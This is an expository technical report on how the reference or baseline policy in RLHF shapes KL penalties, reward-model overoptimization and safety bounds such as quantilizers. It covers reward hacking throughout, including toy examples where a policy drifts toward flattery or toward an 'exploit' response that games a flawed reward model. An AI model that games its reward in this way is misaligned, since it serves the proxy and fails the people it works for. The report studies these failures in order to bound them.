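# The baseline policy in alignment training: how the choice of reference shapes what safety guarantees mean

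## What a baseline policy is and the jobs it does

In language model training, a baseline policy is a policy that the model starts from, stays close to or has to beat. A policy gives the probability of each possible response to each prompt, so a language model is itself a policy. To make a model more helpful or less harmful, developers train it to give high-scoring responses more often. Because the scores are imperfect, they also compare the model with a baseline as it changes. The choice of baseline affects how the training behaves and what anyone can prove about it.

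### The usual training sequence

Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces the SFT model. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the SFT model so that its responses earn more reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how these steps turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

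Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had earlier trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Their SFT models learned from summaries that the posters had written, drawn from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. They released 64,832 judgments comparing pairs of summaries. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

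The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the reward, a single number for the quality of a response. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Developers fit $r$ by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

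The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the zero point is a matter of convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates a summary above the average human-written one, but not necessarily above the SFT model's summaries.

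Reinforcement learning then maximizes this reward minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the reward for a response that is much more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the summarization work, the reference was the SFT model.

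### Why a learned reward needs a nearby baseline

A reward model learns only from the responses that people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes the case where all of those responses come from the SFT model. Even with unlimited comparisons of SFT responses, fitting the reward model finds the parameters that best predict human choices between those responses. After a few updates the policy produces different responses, and other parameters would usually predict human choices between the new responses better.

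The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent human preferences exactly. If some setting of its parameters were exactly right, training on enough varied data could in principle find it. Such a setting seems unlikely to exist for a network that approximates human judgment. Even if it does, the training data is finite and includes few or no examples of what the policy now writes.

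Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for high scores, including mistaken ones. The proxy reward (the imperfect score that training maximizes) keeps rising while the true reward (what people actually want) stalls or falls. This is usually called overoptimization. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already justified the penalty as a way to keep the policy in the range where the learned reward is valid.

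The penalty had other purposes from the beginning. It keeps the policy from giving only one kind of answer. In the 2019 experiments on continuing a text in a given style, it was also part of the task. People judged only the style, and the researchers relied on closeness to the baseline, the original model, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Ackermann and colleagues propose correcting the reward model instead of relying on the penalty alone. They reuse the old comparisons but give each one a weight. To calculate it, they divide the current policy's probability of each of the two responses by the SFT model's, then multiply the two ratios. This gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. Their bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy favours responses that the SFT model almost never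 wrote.

### Measuring the distance

The standard measure is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), the average log-ratio of two policies' probabilities over responses sampled from the first:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a frank one and a flattering one. The reference gives the frank response 99% and the flattering one 1%. Training moves both to 50%. Then

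$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx -0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61 \text{ nats,}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At a penalty strength of 0.1 the move costs 0.16 units of reward on average, so it pays if flattery raises the average score by more than that.

The order of the two policies matters. Sampling from the reference instead gives about 0.64 nats, because the reference seldom produces the flattering response whose probability changed most. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this kind of training normally computes the penalty on samples from the model being trained, so the penalty is large when that model puts substantial probability where the reference put little.

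Chi-squared divergence reacts much more sharply to large ratios, since it squares them before averaging:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1$$

In the example, the chi-squared divergence is about 24. If the flattering response had started at 0.1% instead of 1%, the chi-squared divergence would be about 249, while the KL divergence would increase by only 1.15 nats, to 2.76.

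Ratios of that size are easy to reach with whole responses. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so small changes compound. Making each token of a 40-token summary 10% more likely makes the whole summary about 45 times as likely.

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. Coverage is how much probability a baseline or a dataset gives to the responses that another policy would produce. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models with the usual output layer give every response some probability, so in theory their support is complete. But a kind of summary that appears once in a million samples would probably be missing from a dataset of 64,832 pairs.

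### The jobs

Researchers use "baseline" for policies that serve quite different purposes. The table lists each purpose and the name the rest of this report uses for it. One row mentions pessimism, which means ranking policies by the lowest reward consistent with the data.

| Job | What the policy does | In the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model ($\pi_0$) | Supplies the weights from which training begins | SFT model |
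| Reference policy ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) | Gives the point from which a penalty measures distance | Frozen copy of the SFT model |
| Data policy ($\pi_{\text{data}}$) | Produces the responses that people compare | SFT model, often mixed with other sources |
| Subtracted baseline ($\pi_{\text{sub}}$) | Has its expected reward subtracted inside a pessimistic objective | None |
| Comparator policy ($\pi_c$) | Sets the performance that a theorem says the trained model will nearly match | No theorem, though evaluations often compare with the SFT model |
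| Harm threshold | Has the true reward below which training counts as harmful | Usually the SFT model, seldom stated |

Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models to sample the first summaries for comparison, initialize both the policy and the reward model, anchor the penalty, and serve as baselines in evaluation. Ackermann and colleagues use one symbol for the policy that initializes training, anchors the penalty, and generates the data. This shorthand is reasonable when one model fills all three roles, but it makes it easy to apply an argument about one role to another without noticing.

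Even the summarization project did not fit the shorthand entirely. Its labelers also compared summaries from the current policy, human writers and various other systems, so the data policy was a mixture. The roles can also conflict. Developers want to improve on the SFT model, but the penalty keeps the new model close to it, and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that this can limit performance.

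### Pulling the jobs apart

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the starting model from the effect of the source of the responses. The researchers took two checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Each checkpoint generated a fixed set of answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with random rewards that were the same for both checkpoints within each set. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times, for 500 updates a run.

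| Source of responses | Starting model | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Changing the starting model while holding the responses and rewards fixed multiplied the mean gain by roughly five or more. Changing only the source of the responses also made a large difference. The runs varied widely (one reached 80% in a group whose mean gain was 4.5 points), so the exact means deserve little weight. The experiment also did not involve human comparisons or a learned reward. It does establish that the starting model and the model that wrote the data are separate causes of what training achieves, even though the standard recipe gives no way to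 tell them apart.

The reference policy can also differ from the data policy. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) first trains on pairs sampled from the SFT model, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It then uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for distance from the DPO model. A policy identical to the DPO model therefore incurs no penalty, even though it has already moved away from the SFT model. The case for a penalty was that a learned reward is reliable near the responses people compared. If those responses came from the SFT model, staying close to a different reference doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to them.

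### Two things that are easily mistaken for the reference policy

Reinforcement learning has an older use of "baseline" that refers to a number instead of a policy. Policy-gradient methods, which include most of the algorithms for this kind of training, sample responses and raise or lower their probabilities according to reward. The samples are noisy, so the algorithm first subtracts a typical reward $b$:

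$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the update pushes the model towards the first answer and away from the rest. Lambert notes that subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The subtraction reduces noise in the gradient estimate but does not keep the model near any earlier behaviour. In a pessimistic objective, by contrast, the subtracted baseline can change which policy comes out best.

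The other source of confusion is the previous iterate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in both the summarization and InstructGPT work, collects a batch of responses from the current model, keeps that version as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and takes one or more update steps on the batch. For each token, it computes the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ and clips it to a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token's ratio passes the edge of the band in the direction the reward favours, that token stops contributing to the update.

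This limits how much the policy can change in each round but not in total. Each new batch comes with a new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the band moves with it. A token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth in each of twenty rounds ends at 38%. The reference policy stays fixed, so the penalty measures the whole change.

GRPO's usual objective contains the group average, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in one formula, and the terms are easy to confuse. Lambert, too, at one point calls the previous iterate the "reference" policy, in quotation marks. Lambert also observes that developers often take a single gradient step per batch. The current model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are then identical at the update, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Only the KL penalty in the objective can then restrain the update, and many recipes for training reasoning models now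 switch it off. Such a recipe has no reference policy, but people can still ask whether training made the model worse than the one it started from.

A claim that training is safe is incomplete unless it specifies which model or person the trained model is compared with. In the summarization study, people preferred the large supervised model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time. A guarantee that further training will do no worse than that supervised model therefore allows summaries that lose to the human-written ones more often than they win. A guarantee of doing no worse than the human writers would be stricter, though the mathematics might look much the same.

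## The KL penalty and the model it anchors to

Most developers who train on a learned reward still use a KL penalty to keep the model near a reference policy. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular choice as of 2026. A short formula gives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward for any reward, penalty strength and reference policy. One can use this formula to work out what the penalty protects against, and much of that protection depends on the reference policy.

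### The policy that training aims for

Averaged over the possible responses to one prompt, the penalized reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the maximum, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

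Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Zhang (2026) states the same identity in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. The identity means that training with a KL penalty amounts to reducing the distance between the model and $\pi^*$.

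Comparing two responses removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Under the optimal policy, two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy, so if the SFT model has a bad habit that the reward model fails to detect, the optimal policy keeps it. A response with zero probability in the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, but this rarely helps because a language model normally gives every response some probability. When rewards differ, the ratio changes by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 5 units makes a response about 148 times as likely relative to the other as it was in the reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same lead makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

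Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence term, and the trained model approximates the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. On their account, the penalty would therefore be needed even if the reward measured exactly what people want, to preserve the variety and fluency of the original model. The same reading covers hard rules. For a chatbot that must never curse, the evidence term is 0 for any response that contains a curse and 1 for all others, so the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities.

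The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing $\beta$, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine it. A mistaken score counts as evidence as much as an accurate one, so the prior protects against the mistake only if it gave the response a low enough probability.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that a KL penalty preserves diversity and helps generalization when the base model is capable, but can hold back learning when the base model is weak.

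### Three responses, two baselines

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is ordinary, B is good, and C exploits a flaw in the reward model. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and $\beta$ is 1. The table gives the optimal policy for two reference policies that differ almost only in how likely C is.

| Response | Proxy reward | First reference | Optimum | Second reference | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
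| A (ordinary) | 0 | 90% | 26.7% | 90% | 76.8% |
| B (good) | 1 | 9.99% | 8.0% | 10% | 23.2% |
| C (exploit) | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 65.3% | 1 in 100 million | 0.02% |

In the first case, C's weight is $0.0001 \times e^{10} \approx 2.2$, against 0.9 for A and 0.27 for B. C becomes the most likely response, and even B, the good response, becomes less likely than before training. In the second case, C's weight is 0.0002, and training more than doubles the probability of B, as the developers hoped. The reward model, its flaw and the penalty are identical in the two cases.

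C overtakes A when its lead in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer than A it was under the reference. That threshold is 9.1 for the first reference and 18.3 for the second, and C's lead divided by $\beta$ is 10. Halving $\beta$ doubles this to 20, so C overtakes A under the second reference too and ends at 75%. No value of $\beta$ is therefore safe or unsafe by itself. To judge whether a value is safe, developers would need to know how likely the worst exploits are under the reference, and they usually don't know what those exploits are. If the reference is only an imitation of careful people, it may also produce these exploits more often than those people would.

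The table shows optima, which a training run may not reach. Training can reinforce C directly only after sampling it. C would appear about 100 times in a million samples from the first reference, but has about a 1% chance of appearing in a million from the second. The second reference therefore gives some extra protection, but a model that learns from similar, milder exploits could become more likely to produce C without having sampled it.

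### How much a KL budget allows

Developers sometimes set a target for the KL divergence and adjust $\beta$ during training to stay near it, as in the 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences. The target then roughly limits the divergence, which raises the question of how likely a bad event could become within that limit.

Let the event be any set of responses, such as all those that contain working instructions for a crime. Write $p$ for its probability under the reference policy and $q$ for its probability under the trained model. Sorting responses into two groups, those in the event and those outside it, discards detail, and discarding detail can never increase the KL divergence (the data processing inequality). The total divergence $K$ must therefore be at least the divergence between the two groups:

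$$K \;\geq\; q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this inequality for a welcome event, a correct answer to a mathematics problem, to show how far a model must move from its reference to solve problems it almost always fails. For a harmful event the same inequality gives a ceiling on $q$. For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, the ceilings are:

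| Total KL budget | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 76% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% |

A policy can reach these ceilings exactly by scaling up the probability of every response in the event by one factor and scaling down the rest by another. Whether training produces such a policy depends on the reward, since the model would have to use its whole budget on this one event.

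Under a fixed KL budget, making an event rarer in the reference model does surprisingly little to lower the maximum probability the trained model can give it. If the event's reference probability is one in a trillion, a budget of 10 nats still allows 39%. If $\beta$ is fixed instead, making an event a million times rarer in the reference model also makes its odds after training a million times smaller, provided the rest of the policy hardly changes. A fixed budget mostly removes that protection because $\beta$ can fall until the KL divergence reaches the budget.

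These figures all refer to the total KL divergence for a whole response. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) expresses this total as the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The per-token average is much smaller. For example, the 13.8 nats that make a one-in-a-million event certain average 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. A fixed per-token limit also becomes looser as responses get longer. A limit of 0.01 nats per token permits 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000, which raises the ceiling on that event's probability from 9.5% to 76%.

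Developers can use the formula to compute an optimum separately for each next token or once for the whole response. Zhang shows that the two generally give different policies when the per-token computation uses the advantages of the policy that generated the data.

### Overoptimization measured against KL

The first systematic measurements of overoptimization plotted results against KL divergence from the initial model. To avoid the expense of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They optimized GPT-3-series policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score during optimization.

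They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, at about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, at about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner.

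Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model earned a higher proxy score at each KL divergence but no measurably higher gold score. The penalized run settled at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through, so the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would. This is compatible with the formula for $\pi^*$, which gives the highest proxy reward at a given divergence and implies nothing about the true reward. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. PPO's clipping also slowed the policy's movement in every run, even without the penalty.

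*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to their results, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the curve, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

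#### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues did not estimate the KL divergence of best-of-n from samples. They used a formula that was already common:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the usual formula for the KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and its reference model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the reference model produces two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even if best-of-$n$ selected the better response every time, the divergence would be only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

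The formula is nearly exact when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, so that the same response rarely appears twice in a batch. This is often true of long free-form answers but not of yes-or-no answers. Gao's experiments used open-ended instructions, so the correction probably changes their curves little. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to more realistic rewards and gave conditions under which it holds with equality.

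Two methods with the same accurately measured KL can differ greatly in risk. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any event by at most $n$, so with $n = 1{,}000$, a one-in-a-million event can reach at most 0.1%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If KL were the only constraint, the same 5.9 nats that best-of-1,000 uses would allow the event's probability to reach about 48%. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize, and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two.

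#### Where the square root comes from

Korbak and colleagues listed one regularity that their Bayesian account could not explain: during training, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the optimum does supply an upper limit of that shape. No policy can achieve a penalized reward above $\beta \log Z$, so any policy with divergence $K$ satisfies

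$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\leq\; \beta K + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. The inequality is true for every positive $\beta$, and it is tightest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

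If a policy's KL divergence from the reference is one nat, its average reward can be at most 1.4 standard deviations above the reference's. At 10 nats, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations. Mroueh proved this bound for any reward whose extreme values under the reference are no more common than in a normal distribution, and noted that no training algorithm can beat it.

This bound ignores how much the developers know about the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. The gain in true reward over the reference then satisfies

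$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimization. The useful KL budget grows logarithmically with data, so 500 times as many comparisons add only 6.2 nats.

To test this, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable gain fitted the square root of $\log M$ ($R^2 = 0.992$) much better than the square root of $M$ (0.803). A fit to $\log M$ scored 0.990, so the data barely distinguish it from the square root of $\log M$ for that proxy. The tests selected or reweighted samples from the reference instead of training a policy, and a model supplied all the labels. The results still change how to read the 2022 curves, because the KL divergence at which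 the true reward peaks depends on how many comparisons the developers collected and is not a constant of the method.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

The square-root bound relies on extreme rewards being rare enough, and the exploit in the three-response example violates that condition. Under the first reference, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.32. A normally distributed reward with that spread could rise by at most 1.04 at the optimum's KL divergence of 5.4 nats, but the proxy reward rises by 6.5, almost all of it from C.

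In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso modeled the proxy reward as the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They proved that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, and that these policies achieve essentially no more true reward than the reference if the true reward is light-tailed.

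The proof works by making extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. Raising their frequency to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least about 10, but requires only 0.00015 nats. Under this second policy, 99,999 out of 100,000 responses come from the reference's ordinary behaviour, so the average true reward hardly changes.

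The same method fails when the tail is light. If the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the average error by 10 in this way takes about 10 nats of KL divergence, however large $t$ is. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

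They then looked at two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Scores on random tokens were ambiguous for Starling and light-tailed for the smaller model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed exploits that need little KL divergence therefore seem unlikely for these models.

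However, the tests measured the tail of the whole reward, which is only indirect evidence about the error, and the authors expect that real errors are not independent of the true reward. They also note that the bad policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them. A bounded reward removes the heavy tail but not exploits like C, whose reward is only 10. Some guarantees use the chi-squared divergence instead of KL because it penalizes jumps like C's more heavily.

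### The penalty as code applies it

So far the penalty has been the exact KL divergence from the trained model to the reference. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. Two estimates are common. For a response $y$ from the model being trained, they are

$$k_1 = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

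Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the KL divergence, and $k_3$ is popular because it is never negative and usually less noisy. PPO implementations typically subtract $k_1$ from the reward, while GRPO adds $k_3$ to the loss and differentiates it.

Tang and Munos showed that the second approach does not apply the intended penalty. Changing the model alters both the estimate for each response and which responses the model produces, but differentiating the estimate accounts only for the first effect. If the code differentiates $k_1$, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty only adds noise. If it differentiates $k_3$, the average gradient is that of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence in the opposite order. For responses of many tokens, this last result holds only token by token. Tang and Munos call the opposite order "reverse KL", while Lambert and many others use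 that name for the usual order.

Reversing the order changes the optimum to

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example, the exploit now ends at 90% under *both* references. Because this average runs over samples from the reference, the only real restraint is the penalty for making A and B too rare. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version: everything except the highest-scoring strategy receives a combined probability of at most $\beta$ divided by that strategy's lead over the runner-up. Here that is 1/9, or 11%. Under the second reference, C's rarity still makes it hard for training to discover, but the penalty no longer helps.

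Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compared how strongly the two versions resist changes to the model. If a response's probability rises from 1% to 50%, subtracting $k_1$ from the reward opposes the rise with a weight of 3.9, the logarithm of the probability ratio. Differentiating $k_3$ gives a weight of 0.98, and this weight never exceeds 1. They also proved that differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the same average gradient as subtracting $k_1$, provided the samples come from the current model.

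The difference matters little while the model stays near its reference, because the two orders then almost coincide. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, the correct penalty and the differentiated $k_3$ gave similar results. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two policies started far apart, differentiating $k_3$ did little to reduce the intended divergence.

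Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with each of the four combinations:

| Estimate | Where the code uses it | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
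| $k_3$ | Loss | Opposite order, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward gave higher accuracy. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) likewise found that the usual order worked better than the opposite one in mathematical reasoning. These experiments based the reward on whether the final answer was correct, so they show which version trains a more accurate model, but not which one better restrains a model that is exploiting a learned reward.

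## Guarantees measured from the baseline

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum implies nothing about the true reward. Some theorems do bound the harm from optimizing a proxy, but only relative to a baseline, so leaving a bad baseline unchanged would satisfy most of them.

### Quantilizers

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will take a disastrous one if it scores highest. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more cautious design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the baseline's probability, and picks at random from what is left. The baseline might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer copies the baseline. As $q$ approaches zero,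 it approaches the highest-scoring action that the baseline ever takes.

Throwing away all but a fraction $q$ of the probability scales up the rest by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[c].$$

This holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. With $q = 0.01$, the expected cost is at most 100 times the baseline's. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. If the baseline causes one in every thousand actions, the limit is 10%, and if it causes one in every hundred, the limit is 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

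In the earlier example with an ordinary response A, a good response B and an exploit C, the reference gave C a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the KL-penalized optimum raised it to 65%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ and the same baseline gives C only 1% and B the other 99%, because it can multiply a response's baseline probability by at most $1/q$, which here is 100. Best-of-$n$ sampling has the same kind of cap, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, but a KL budget alone does not.

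Taylor also showed that quantilizing has the highest expected score of any policy that respects this limit for every possible cost. A policy that makes one action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the baseline does will break the limit if that action is the only costly one. Each action's probability is therefore capped at $1/q$ times its baseline probability, and a policy maximizes its expected score under these caps by filling them in order, starting with the highest-scoring action.

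#### When the limit on cost is useful

A limit on cost is not yet a limit on how badly things go overall. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, split the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the baseline $k$ on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{proxy reward}] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

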